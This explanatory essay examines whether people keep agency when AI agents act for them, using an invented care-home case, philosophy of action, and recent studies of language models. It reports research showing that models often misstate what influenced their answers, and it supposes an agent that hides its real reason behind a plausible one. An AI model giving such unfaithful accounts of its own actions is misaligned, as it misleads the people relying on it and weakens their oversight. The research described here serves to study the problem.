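# Human agency and AI agents: whether people can keep agency when machines know and act

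## The question and the terms it needs

Agency is the capacity to act, or the exercise of that capacity, as when a person chooses a flat, writes a letter or refuses an order. Philosophers, lawyers and social scientists have long argued about what agency requires. Computer scientists borrowed the word "agent" for their programs in the 1970s, and software companies now sell "AI agents" to the public. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a given goal with limited supervision, choosing steps and using tools to carry them out. It may search the web, write and run a program, fill in a form or pay a bill, and the person who set the goal may see little besides the result.

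Such systems raise two questions. The first is in what sense they are agents. The second is whether the people they act for keep a kind of agency worth having. Human agency here means a person's ability to form aims, decide and act on them, and affect what happens.

In an invented case, Ana asks an AI agent to arrange care for her father, who can no longer live alone. The agent reads his records, ranks three homes, drafts a message to her brother, and books a place when she clicks "approve". Ana wanted a home for her father and got one, and she could have refused it. But she may not know why the agent ranked the homes as it did, or whether one it didn't list would have suited him better. If the message goes out as drafted, her brother will read words about their father that Ana did not choose. It isn't obvious whether she decided where her father will live or only let it happen.

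### Two senses of "agent"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent very generally as a being with the capacity to act. The word can be used even more loosely, as in its earliest recorded use in English, which the encyclopedia's *Notes to Agency* traces to a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force that acts on matter. Chemists still speak of bleaching agents. Philosophers usually use the word more narrowly, to mean a being that does things intentionally.

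In its other old sense, an agent is someone who acts for another person, such as an estate agent, a literary agent or a solicitor who signs on a client's behalf. The person or body an agent acts for is the principal, and delegation is handing a task or decision to someone who will act in one's name. A solicitor is Ana's agent because Ana has given the solicitor authority and the solicitor owes it to her to use that authority for her ends. Without that relation, even someone far better at the work would have no authority to sign for her.

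These senses can be nearly opposite. The psychologist Stanley Milgram, who studied how far people would go in obeying orders to hurt someone, used "agentic state" for the condition of a person who merely carries out another's wishes. A company that advertises "agentic AI" is promising initiative, which is roughly what a person in Milgram's agentic state lacks. *Learning Agency in an AI World*, in the Ivey Business Journal, describes an April 2026 conference at Western University in Ontario where the computer scientist Dan Lizotte contrasted Milgram's usage with the common use of "agency" to mean autonomy.

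The phrase "AI agent" suggests both that a system can get things done and that it is on the user's side, but evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) quotes two terms from a nonprofit advocacy group that distinguish these ideas. "Agenticity" is the degree to which a system can adaptably achieve complex goals with little direct supervision. "Agentiality" is the degree to which it has actual authority to represent the user and can do so well. If the firm behind Ana's agent took a commission from one of the three homes, the agent would be just as capable, but Ana would have good reason to doubt that it was acting for her.

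Ana is herself an agent in both senses, because she acts and she acts for her father. He is the one who will live in the home, so he is a second principal, and his agency is at stake along with hers.

### How an AI agent works

The core of a present-day AI agent is a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text and, these days, on images and computer code as well. Given some text, the model produces more text. On its own it can write "book the room" and nothing will happen. The rest is ordinary software, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the harness. In Ana's case the two would work together roughly like this:

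1. The harness assembles a text for the model. It contains Ana's goal, the developer's standing instructions, a list of tools (open a file, search, send a message, make a booking) and a record of everything so far.
2. The model produces a reply, which may include some reasoning about the task and a request for a tool, such as opening the father's records.
3. The harness runs the tool and adds whatever comes back to the record.
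4. The harness passes the longer record to the model, which produces the next step in the light of it. If one home turns out to have no free places, the next search can leave it out.
5. The loop goes round until the model reports that it has finished, the harness hits a limit on time or money, or the next step needs Ana's consent.

The model typically keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an agent's memory consists of the record and any notes that the harness stores and supplies later. The "approve" button is also part of the harness. A developer chose to require a click for a booking but not for ranking the homes, and could easily have put the pause somewhere else.

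The line between a chatbot and an agent is partly a matter of convention. Bent proposes three minimum conditions for an agent: it has lasting, measurable effects on its surroundings, it pursues a goal through several planned steps, and it keeps an up-to-date picture of the situation. Ana's agent meets all three, unlike a program that answers one question about care homes without keeping a record of it.

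How much these systems do unaided varies a good deal, even inside one company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has estimated how often agents complete the tasks its own researchers give them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in the company's earlier figures, for January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human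 intervention. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes another much-quoted number that is easy to misread, the "time horizon" of each model it tests. This is the length of task, timed on human experts, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the figure measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. METR's tasks have also mostly been ones that a computer can mark. When METR added more open-ended work in November 2026, the models did worse, and its staff found that none of the evaluations the models had designed were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon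 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These studies did not test searches for a care home, but Ana's task looks more like the open-ended kind, because no test she could run that evening would tell her whether she had the right home.

### Autonomy, for a machine and for a person

"Autonomous" has a similar problem. When it describes a machine, it means operating without supervision. In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025), a computer scientist and a philosopher, list seven capacities that make up agency in varying degrees, including representing the world, having goals, planning and learning. The last is autonomy, the capacity to exercise the other six more or less without outside control. Their example is a driverless taxi. It would be of little use if the passenger had to specify every action, and in an emergency it has no time to consult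 anyone. So the passenger gets the journey by giving up control over how it goes, and Chai and Railton trace the distinctive risks of AI agents to that exchange.

A person is autonomous when she governs herself by values she accepts on reflection. Ana is autonomous if she picks the home nearest her brother because she has thought about it and believes that visits will matter more to her father than a bigger room. Autonomy in this sense depends little on whether anyone supervises her. She can take a doctor's advice, or let her brother handle the money, and still govern herself, whereas someone left alone with the decision might make it out of panic and so fail to. The taxi can drive all night unsupervised, but nobody supposes that it has reflected on whether its trips are worthwhile.

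Giving the machine more autonomy could therefore increase or reduce Ana's. She is probably better able to choose by her own judgment if the agent makes the phone calls and leaves her an afternoon to visit the homes, and probably less able if it gives her a single recommendation before she has worked out what she cares about. The effect depends on what the agent takes over and when, so we can't predict it from how long the agent can run unsupervised.

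### What computer scientists and philosophers mean

On 22 May 2026, philosophers and AI researchers met in Montreal to ask whether they mean the same thing by "agency". It seems they often do not. Facal (2026) reported on the meeting in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, written for IVADO, the AI research consortium that held it.

Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a philosopher at McGill University, most directly contrasted what "agent" means in computer science and in philosophy. In computer science, an agent is a system that performs goal-directed tasks using external tools, reasoning processes and real-time information. In philosophy, he suggested, an agent interacts with its surroundings, adapts to them and pursues ends of its own. AI agents do the first two, but their goals come from outside. Ana's agent is therefore not an agent in the philosophical sense, because finding a home was her idea.

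The test may be too strict. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, cautioned on the same panel against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, who are shaped by biology and upbringing. Ana did not invent her wish to look after an ageing parent from nothing. If a goal has to originate with the agent, it's hard to see who passes. A better test would be whether the agent can revise its final goals, wherever they came from. Chai and Railton observe that people and other natural agents do this, while the freedom of current AI systems is mostly limited to sub-goals and plans. That difference holds despite Sebo's objection, but it could shrink in future products.

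Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety at HEC Montréal, treated agency as a matter of degree and offered indicators that an engineer can look for: pursuit of goals, long-term planning, direct impact on the world and flexible behaviour. She argued that the kinds of agency that matter in many questions of safety and governance do not require consciousness. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, denied that large language models are agents in any meaningful sense. In her view, they reproduce statistical patterns in language and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. She saw a more immediate danger in people treating them as agents anyway.

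Much of this disagreement goes away once it is clear what each of them needs the word for. A regulator deciding whether booking agents need a licence can use Maharaj's indicators and ignore the rest. But if Ana wonders whether the agent really *thought* the second home was unsuitable, the indicators won't help her, and she needs an answer to Hattiangadi's question.

The division does not follow academic departments neatly either. Sebo, the philosopher, recognises a minimal form of agency that consists of goal-directed, adaptive behaviour and does not require beliefs. Clémence Bergerot, whose research uses reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), found only limited, rudimentary forms of agency in systems trained this way. Computer scientists have also disagreed among themselves for decades. Bent quotes Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who in 1995 distinguished a weak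 notion of agency from a stronger one and feared that "agent" might become a "noise term". Bent proposes a new word, "agenticness", for the engineering sense and leaves "agency" to the philosophers.

### How the first question bears on the second

Whether Ana kept her agency depends partly on what agency is. If it is the power to bring about what one wants, she has gained some, because she now has a place she would otherwise have had to find herself. If it requires acting for reasons, the answer depends largely on whether she had reasons for choosing *this* home or only a reason to click. Some accounts attribute action to people and things together, so that neither Ana nor the software made the choice alone.

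It also depends on whether the machine has any agency. If Hattiangadi is right that it has none, the booking was Ana's own act, done with a complicated instrument, or partly the act of the people who built the instrument. If the system does weigh considerations and act on them, Ana has delegated, as she might to a solicitor. People don't usually lose their agency by hiring solicitors, provided they can instruct, question and dismiss them. An "approve" button looks like a power of that sort, but participants in Montreal doubted that formal oversight is enough, because users may gradually come to defer to a system that is right most of the time.

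Xabier Barandiaran, a philosopher at the University of the Basque Country, told the symposium that current AI may be best understood as intelligence without agency. He said it can still profoundly change human agency, because it operates inside the language and social settings in which people make decisions and coordinate with one another.

People's beliefs about the machine also matter, whether or not they are true. At the Western University conference, Isam Faik, who studies digital innovation, argued that crediting machines with agency cedes power to them and spreads responsibility so thinly that accountability suffers. The power may instead go to the people behind the machines and those who control the data. If Ana's brother asks why their father is in this home and she answers that the agent chose it, she is doing what Faik describes. Whether her answer is also false depends on the first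 question.

We can answer parts of the second question without answering the first. If Ana never learns to compare care homes because software always does it for her, she lacks that skill whatever the software turns out to be. But it is harder to say who decided, or who must answer to her father if the home is bad, without first knowing whose action the booking was.

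## Acting for reasons and knowing what one is doing

To say whose action the booking was, we need to know what makes an event an action. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if you subtract the fact that your arm goes up from the fact that you raise it. Ana's arm may rise in the same way when someone tickles her in her sleep as when she hails a taxi, but she is acting only when she hails the taxi. The usual answer is that the difference is her intention.

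### One event under several descriptions

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), and Donald Davidson, in papers that began to appear in 1963, established the standard conception of action, on which an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. In an example of Davidson's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a man turns on a light by flipping a switch, and the light alerts a burglar he doesn't know is there. Davidson counts flipping the switch, turning on the light and alerting the burglar as one event. It is intentional under the first two descriptions but not the third. Alerting the burglar is still something the man did, because the same event was intentional under the other descriptions.

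Ana's click works the same way. By clicking "approve", she booked a place for her father and, because she hadn't read the contract, unknowingly bound him to three months' notice. She clicked and booked intentionally, so the booking was her action, whatever the software turns out to be. It is less clear how much of it she intended. If the agent put that home first because of its night staff, and Ana never learned this, she chose the home with the best night staff unintentionally, much as the man alerted the burglar.

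For the software to have acted too, it must have done something intentionally in its own right. A motion sensor can turn on a light and alert a burglar, but nothing it does is intentional under any description.

### Reasons as causes

Davidson also wanted to explain what it is to do something for a reason. In his account, a reason consists of a desire for some end and a belief that the action will serve it. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Suppose Larry also likes cream soda and knows that Gus sells it. Wanting soda would make sense of the trip just as well, but it isn't why he went. Davidson held that the difference can only be that the desire for a haircut caused Larry to go and the desire for soda didn't. This turns the standard conception into a causal theory, on which an intentional action is behaviour that the agent's mental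 states both cause and make sense of.

Davidson's opponents, mostly followers of Wittgenstein, thought that a reason makes an action intelligible without being its cause. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, but that a person can't count as intentionally signalling a turn without wanting or intending to signal one. Davidson replied that a cause and its effect remain distinct even when we describe the effect in terms of the cause. For example, a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but this definition doesn't prevent the sun from being its cause.

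Anyone who still prefers a non-causal theory needs another way to identify Larry's real reason. One proposal is to ask what the person would have done if circumstances had been different. For example, Mary eats asparagus for her health and not for the taste if she would still eat it if it tasted dull, but wouldn't if it were unhealthy. Researchers now test language models in much the same way.

Davidson himself saw that being caused by the right mental states isn't enough to make an action intentional. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of the man on his rope, and who knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In another of Davidson's cases,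 a man shoots at his enemy and misses widely, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired on purpose and wanted the death he caused, yet it seems wrong to call the killing intentional.

Philosophers have tried many ways to repair the account. Some require that the outcome follow the agent's plan, which rules out the case of the pigs. Others require that the movement be sensitive to circumstances. The climber fails this test because he would have released his hands in the same way if the rope had been sticky. Kieran Setiya adds that the desire must keep guiding the behaviour after setting it off. None of these proposals has won general agreement.

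An AI agent does fairly well on sensitivity. If the booking form returns an error, the agent changes its next step. But a thermostat also responds when the room warms up, and the causal theory requires the feedback to work through beliefs and desires. We therefore can't use the theory to decide whether Ana's agent acts for reasons until we know whether it has beliefs and desires.

### Why intentions are more than beliefs and desires

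Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that Davidson had left out the distinct role of intention. I may want clean teeth and believe that a dentist would clean them, but still not go until I intend to. Davidson had come to treat an intention as a judgment that an action is desirable. Bratman objected that someone who only judges holidays in Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie equally desirable will stay at home. They can settle the matter by forming an intention to go to Daytona Beach, without judging that it is better.

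Intentions also coordinate what we do over time. Booking a hotel in Daytona makes sense only if you expect to still be going there in March, so an intention has to resist reconsideration in a way that a passing desire need not. But Sergio Tenenbaum argues that the rules for carrying out a plan are just the rules for any action that takes time, and that once we understand those, we don't need to treat intention as a separate state of mind, as Bratman does.

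Intention in Bratman's sense may be the mental state that AI agents come closest to having. Once an agent's record contains a plan such as "shortlist three homes, then check which have places", later calls to the model tend to follow that plan without reconsidering it and fit other steps around it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which asks whether existing AI systems could have wellbeing, emphasizes such planning. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose characters are programs built around a language model. Each character stores observations, draws reflections from them and plans what to do. The paper treats this as practical reasoning by the model, because the model develops plans that promote the character's goals given the character's beliefs.

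The stored text controls what happens next, but the sceptics dispute whether it is the system's own plan or only a string of characters that we read as a plan.

### The argument that language models do not act

Hattiangadi told the Montreal symposium that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. The argument behind that kind of verdict runs roughly as follows:

1. To act, a system must have beliefs, desires and intentions of its own, and must behave as it does because of them.
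2. A language model has only mappings from inputs to outputs, learned from data.
3. Those mappings are about care homes, or about anything else, only because people read them that way.
4. So a language model has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own, and it does not act.

Step 3 relies on a distinction between derived and intrinsic meaning. Close contour lines on a map mean a steep hill only because map-makers and walkers share a convention, so their meaning is derived. Ana's belief that the hill is steep means what it does without anyone interpreting it, so its meaning is intrinsic. If everything in a language model has only derived meaning, nothing in it is a belief.

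#### Beliefs and desires of one's own

Requiring beliefs and desires is defensible if the requirement defines only one kind of agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* suggests reading the causal theory this way, as an account of intentional agency that leaves room for simpler kinds that don't need beliefs. On this reading, the argument shows at most that language models lack intentional agency. That would still matter to Ana, who wants to know whether the agent had any reason to rank the second home so low.

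The words "of its own" are harder to defend. Facal reports that Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how professionals use AI, drew on Aristotle at the symposium to suggest that natural beings have a source of purpose within them, while artefacts get their purposes from someone else. She suggested that today's AI systems are closer to artefacts. Sebo's reply to Cossette-Lefebvre also works here, since people get their purposes partly from outside.

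A better reason to doubt that the agent's goal is its own is that anyone can easily replace it. Ana's brother could type in the opposite goal (find the cheapest home, however far away) and the same model would pursue it just as readily, but nobody could change Ana's goal this way. The contrast is weaker for tendencies that training has built into a model, such as refusing certain requests, because those persist from one user to the next.

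#### "Only" mappings

Step 2 may be true as a description and still not support the conclusion, because the argument depends heavily on the word "only". List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, answers it with a passage from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which describes a person as about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism, with no extra ingredient. If mindless parts ruled out a mind, we wouldn't have minds. A person can want a haircut even if their brain can be fully described in terms of cells, and it isn't obvious why a full description of a model in terms of numbers should rule out the model wanting something.

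Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. On their view, a belief is roughly a state that evidence produces and that combines with desires to produce action. A line in the record of Ana's agent can fit that description. When a web page shows that a home is full, a line noting this enters the record and, together with the goal, leads the agent to drop the home.

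Sceptics reply that giving the right outputs for the right inputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. This is true, but functionalists also care about how the system gets from inputs to outputs. By their standard, a table that stored a reply to every possible message would have no beliefs, even though its outputs would be right. On their view, whether a model has internal states that play these roles reliably, including in exchanges we haven't examined, is an empirical question.

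Dennett's own proposal is less demanding. We take the intentional stance towards a system when we predict its behaviour by asking what it would do if it had certain beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system. List finds this definition a little too dependent on the interpreter, and asks instead whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent. For free will, he also requires that the system have alternatives to choose from and that its intentional states make the difference to what it does. He doesn't claim that any current AI system meets all three conditions.

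People may take the intentional stance far too easily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which participants watched an animation of triangles and circles and saw pursuit, conflict and fear. Some philosophers think language models are different, because the impression of talking to an agent wore off quickly with early chatbots but now persists. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might only deepen the illusion.

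But seeing a triangle in a film as frightened tells you little about what it would do in a new film. If Ana tells her agent that her father has developed a fear of lifts, she can predict that it will look for a ground-floor room, and she would struggle to make that prediction in any other way. The stance does sometimes fail. Model outputs are partly random, so the same question can get inconsistent answers on different runs. If a solicitor recommended one home at ten o'clock and another at five past, with no new information, we would start to wonder whether she believed either recommendation. On Dennett's test, then, AI agents are probably intentional systems for some purposes and poor ones for others.

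#### Borrowed meaning

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) makes the fullest case that any meaning in a language model's output comes from us. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window and says it is a bat. Whether she has spoken of an animal or of sports equipment depends on which she meant, even if everyone around her would guess wrong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words need such intentions to have meaning, and that a language model can't have the right ones.

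Their reasons concern how the models work. Software first cuts text into short units called tokens, and the token for "bat" gets the same list of numbers whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment. The same kind of network can learn from brain scans or protein structures, and nothing in it marks its numbers as words. Developers train language models to predict tokens, so if the models have any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to follow which. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers something about the F train, whereas a model has no memory of Jackson Heights, only of strings of tokens.

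Some of this argument is too hasty. A model starts with the same numbers for "bat" in every sentence, but each later layer of the network mixes in information from the surrounding words, so the numbers come to differ between a sentence about cricket and one about caves. That doesn't prove that the numbers mean bats, but it weakens the claim that a model has no way to distinguish the two meanings. Training also now involves more than predicting text, since developers use reinforcement learning to reward models for completing tasks. And when Ana's agent sends the name of a home to a booking system, a bed in a particular building becomes unavailable to anyone else. This connects the name to that building in a way that mentioning it in a chatbot's essay on elderly care does not.

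Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen raise a different objection to the argument. In their example, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The proof was Gödel's, but when Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she is still talking about Peano, and what she says about him is false. She can refer to him because she picked up his name from people who do. Perhaps a language model refers to things in the same way, since it learned from text that people wrote.

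Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from Saul Kripke. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, I am not using it to talk about the emperor, so to borrow a name I must intend to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen concede that they have no clear argument that a model can have even this slight intention, but they see none against it either.

The dispute becomes circular here, because whether a model's words have meaning depends on whether it has intentions, and it is hard to credit it with intentions unless something in it has meaning. Dennett would say that human meaning is derived too, since natural selection built our brains to serve ends that were not ours. On that view, Ana and the agent differ only in degree. Anyone who rejects it has to explain where intrinsic meaning comes from, and philosophers have no generally accepted explanation.

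The argument and its critics therefore leave open whether AI agents ever act for reasons. One way to make progress is to consider the ability to tell someone what you are doing and why, which normally comes with acting for a reason.

### Practical knowledge

Anscombe thought that this ability is part of what intentional action is. In her best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down. If asked why, he can answer that he is pumping water. If asked why he is pumping water, he can answer that he is poisoning the people in the house, who will drink water that he knows to be contaminated. He can give these answers without stopping to watch his arm. If he replied instead, "I wasn't aware I was pumping water", he would not be doing so intentionally. Anscombe called this knowledge of what he is doing practical knowledge, and said that he has it "without observation".

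Anscombe explained how practical knowledge differs from ordinary knowledge with a story about a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the detective's record is wrong. But if the man's own list has "butter" on it, the mistake is in what he bought, and he can't fix it by changing the list. Practical knowledge is like the shopping list because it sets the standard the action has to meet.

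Davidson doubted that people acting intentionally always know what they are doing. A man pressing hard on his pen to make ten legible carbon copies may have no confidence that he is succeeding, but Davidson thought that if he is, he is making ten copies intentionally. Anscombe's defenders answer that if he can check the copies and redo the faint ones, he knows that he is *making* ten, though not that he will finish. If he has only one try, they say, his success is too lucky to be intentional.

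John Schwenkler gives a case that is harder to explain away. A man is filling one of several cisterns. He knows some are cracked but not which ones, and his happens to be intact. He is filling it on purpose and is fully in control, yet he can honestly say only that he thinks he is filling it.

Many philosophers have therefore accepted weaker claims about an agent's knowledge of what he is doing. Davidson required only that an agent know what he is doing under one description, such as moving his hand. Sarah Paul holds that we infer what we are doing from a special knowledge of our intentions, so quickly that we don't notice the inference. Peter Carruthers holds that we work out our own actions by the same method we use for other people's, and do it better because we have more information.

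Ana knows without looking that she is finding her father a home. But if her brother asks why she is booking *this* home, she may have to open the agent's summary to find out, as if she were the detective and not the shopper. Varshney, an engineer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and a co-author in philosophy see a general problem with tools that carry out complex tasks by themselves, because such tools make it harder for people to give reasons for what they do.

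### What language models can report about themselves

If Ana has to rely on the agent's account of its own work, it matters whether that account is accurate. Much of the research starts with how confident models say they are. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that, without specific training, the confidence models express in their answers is essentially unrelated to whether the answers are right. Training substantially improved the match between confidence and correctness in all ten models and on all five sets of questions.

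Other results are more favorable to untrained models. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that leading models predict better than chance whether they will succeed at a task, although familiarity with the task doesn't improve their predictions and models trained to reason do no better. It also cites evidence that overconfidence leads AI agents to make poor decisions.

A model that predicts its own performance well may still lack self-knowledge. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared models' estimates of difficulty with their own and one another's results, and found that a model's estimate was about as informative about another model's performance as about its own. We would expect this if models have learned which questions are generally hard but little about their own strengths.

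*MIRROR* (2026) tested whether such knowledge changes what a model does. Models with accurate confidence in single subjects failed to combine those judgments when a task spanned several subjects. Showing the models their calibration scores brought no significant improvement, but an external constraint cut the rate of confident failures from 0.600 to 0.143. For someone in Ana's position, a harness that stops and asks is apparently a better safeguard than a model with a record of its past mistakes.

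#### Looking inward

A more direct approach is to change something inside a model and see whether its report changes. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this by "injecting thoughts". He added a pattern that stands for some concept to a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it works. He told the model that a researcher might be doing this and asked what it noticed. On other trials he added nothing.

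Accounts of the result differ in tone. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 frequently noticed the interference and named the concept, while Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes the same ability as highly unreliable and dependent on context.

The sharpest criticism, from Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), is that in Lindsey's design "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. They could not run this on the Claude models Lindsey had used. Among the openly available models they tried, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced his pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But both also reported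 injected thoughts when the only interference was in the prompt. When Singh and colleagues offered "someone manipulated the text" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues report that Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald reached a related conclusion, that models detect an anomaly but can't identify the concept. Even so, at least one kind of report does depend on the model's internal state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) traced how such a report comes about and found that the model determines *whether* something changed separately from *where*. When the researchers redirected the relevant parts of the network towards a different position in the text, the model reported the change at that position. But the output of a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some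 number got too large would also depend on the internal state, and Singh and colleagues would not call that introspection.

Models can also acquire self-knowledge through training. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Since the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from common sense. Singh and colleagues report that Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may be recalling a stored fact about themselves rather than observing the choice as they make it.

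#### Giving the real cause

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to Davidson's puzzle about Larry. They gave models a question along with a user's suggested answer, and asked each model to end with a line stating what its answer had relied on. Then they removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times to see, as in the asparagus test, what would have happened without the supposed reason. When a model had originally given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model repeated that answer at most once in the reruns, and as making no difference if it did so at least three times.

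Zhou and colleagues scored eleven leading models on "balanced accuracy", the average of how often a model credits a suggestion that influenced it and how often it doesn't credit one that changed nothing. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, and guessing would score 0.50. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had changed nothing.

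One result suggests that the problem lies partly in how models report influences. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning, the text it produces before the answer. It scored 0.74 there, but still scored 0.50 in the final answer, which was all the user saw. When they trained models directly on the final statement, using the results of the removal test as the correct answers, four open models reached 0.85 to 0.90. Training on users' suggestions alone made the models worse at recognising the influence of other sources, such as retrieved documents.

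These were mostly trivia questions, not long tasks, but the same thing could easily happen to Ana. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how a model can rely on a hidden bias while giving a plausible justification that doesn't mention it. Her agent might rank a home first because it appeared first in the search results, then say it chose that home because it is close to her brother.

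Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people, too, often invent explanations of their own behaviour. So the fact that models are often wrong about what caused their behaviour doesn't by itself show that they don't act.

### What the experiments mean on different accounts

On Anscombe's account, most of these experiments test the wrong thing. Someone who detects a thought that a researcher has planted is observing their own internal states, however directly, and practical knowledge does not come from observation. A better test would be what an agent does when its plan and its record disagree, for example when it planned to book a home near Ana's brother but the record shows a booking across town. An agent that cancels the booking is treating its plan like the shopping list, while one that rewrites the plan to match the booking is treating it like the detective's notes.

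Her account also makes sense of a doubt about asking models what they would do in some situation. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model may have no reliable information about how it would behave with tools, since training gives it little incentive to predict its own behavior. When Ana tells her brother that she will visit on Sunday, she usually isn't predicting her own behavior either. She has decided to visit, and her decision will help make the statement true. A model's answer to a questionnaire normally has no such effect, because nothing carries it into the later task. A plan in an agent's working record does have that effect, and to that extent it is more like an expression of intention.

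Davidson's theory makes the work of Zhou and colleagues much more important, because if a reason must be a cause, an explanation that leaves out the cause doesn't give the reason. The model may still have had one. For all the experiment shows, a model that adopts a user's suggestion might have something like a desire to agree, and be acting on it while reporting something else. People also act intentionally on motives they don't admit to. The results count against trusting a model's explanations more than they count against its having reasons.

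Carruthers should be the least troubled by these experiments. If people know their own actions by the same methods they use on others, then models that know themselves this way would differ from people only in being worse at it, and training them on the results of removal tests would be a good way to improve them. Paul's version is more demanding, because the inference has to start from knowledge of one's own intentions, and these experiments do not show that models have such knowledge.

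Philosophers who think of introspection as an inner sense, or as thoughts about one's own thoughts, set a still stricter standard. To introspect in this sense, a model would need states that represent its other states, not merely vary with them. Singh and colleagues conclude that the present evidence doesn't establish that models can do this, but they don't conclude that models can't. They also point out that researchers can inspect a model's workings far more fully than a brain's.

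Fenoglio thinks that no experiment of this kind could settle the matter. He follows the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that giving a reason means making a commitment that others may challenge and that you must then defend, withdraw or take the consequences for. An accurate self-report is not in itself a commitment, however reliable it becomes. Fenoglio acknowledges that no behavioural evidence could meet his criterion, because it concerns a system's standing among people and not its abilities. This is partly a weakness, since it protects the view from refutation. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a standing, but he is right that Ana's agent has none now, because it has nothing to lose by being wrong. If she objects that the home is nowhere near her brother, the agent can simply produce an apology and a new ranking.

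Ana does have something to lose, and her own reasons can be real even when the agent's explanation is false. Suppose she read that the home was close to her brother, believed it, and clicked to approve the home because of it. By Davidson's standard, she acted for that reason. If the home came first only because of its place in the search results, her reason explains why she approved it but not why it was the one she was shown.

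## Agency without a mind

A bacterium that swims towards sugar has no beliefs about sugar, but it still seems to be doing something, unlike a grain of sand drifting through the same water. The bacterium seems to have minimal agency, which is goal-directed self-regulation by a system distinct from its surroundings and doesn't require beliefs or intentions. If Ana's software has minimal agency too, it is a modest kind of agent, even if Hattiangadi is right that it has no beliefs or intentions.

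### Norms that come from the system itself

Xabier Barandiaran, who told the Montreal symposium that current AI may be intelligence without agency, had worked out his conditions for agency more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), require three things of an agent:

1. **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity. A cell builds the membrane that encloses it. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them.
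2. **Interactional asymmetry.** The system actively shapes its exchanges with its surroundings, and does not merely undergo them.
3. **Normativity.** The system regulates those exchanges by a norm that its own organisation generates, so it can fail by its own standard. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity.

They hold that each condition is necessary and that the three together are sufficient. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth meets one of its needs, but the mother is doing the work. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body, but no norm governs it, so it isn't an action. A bacterium that steers towards food meets all three conditions.

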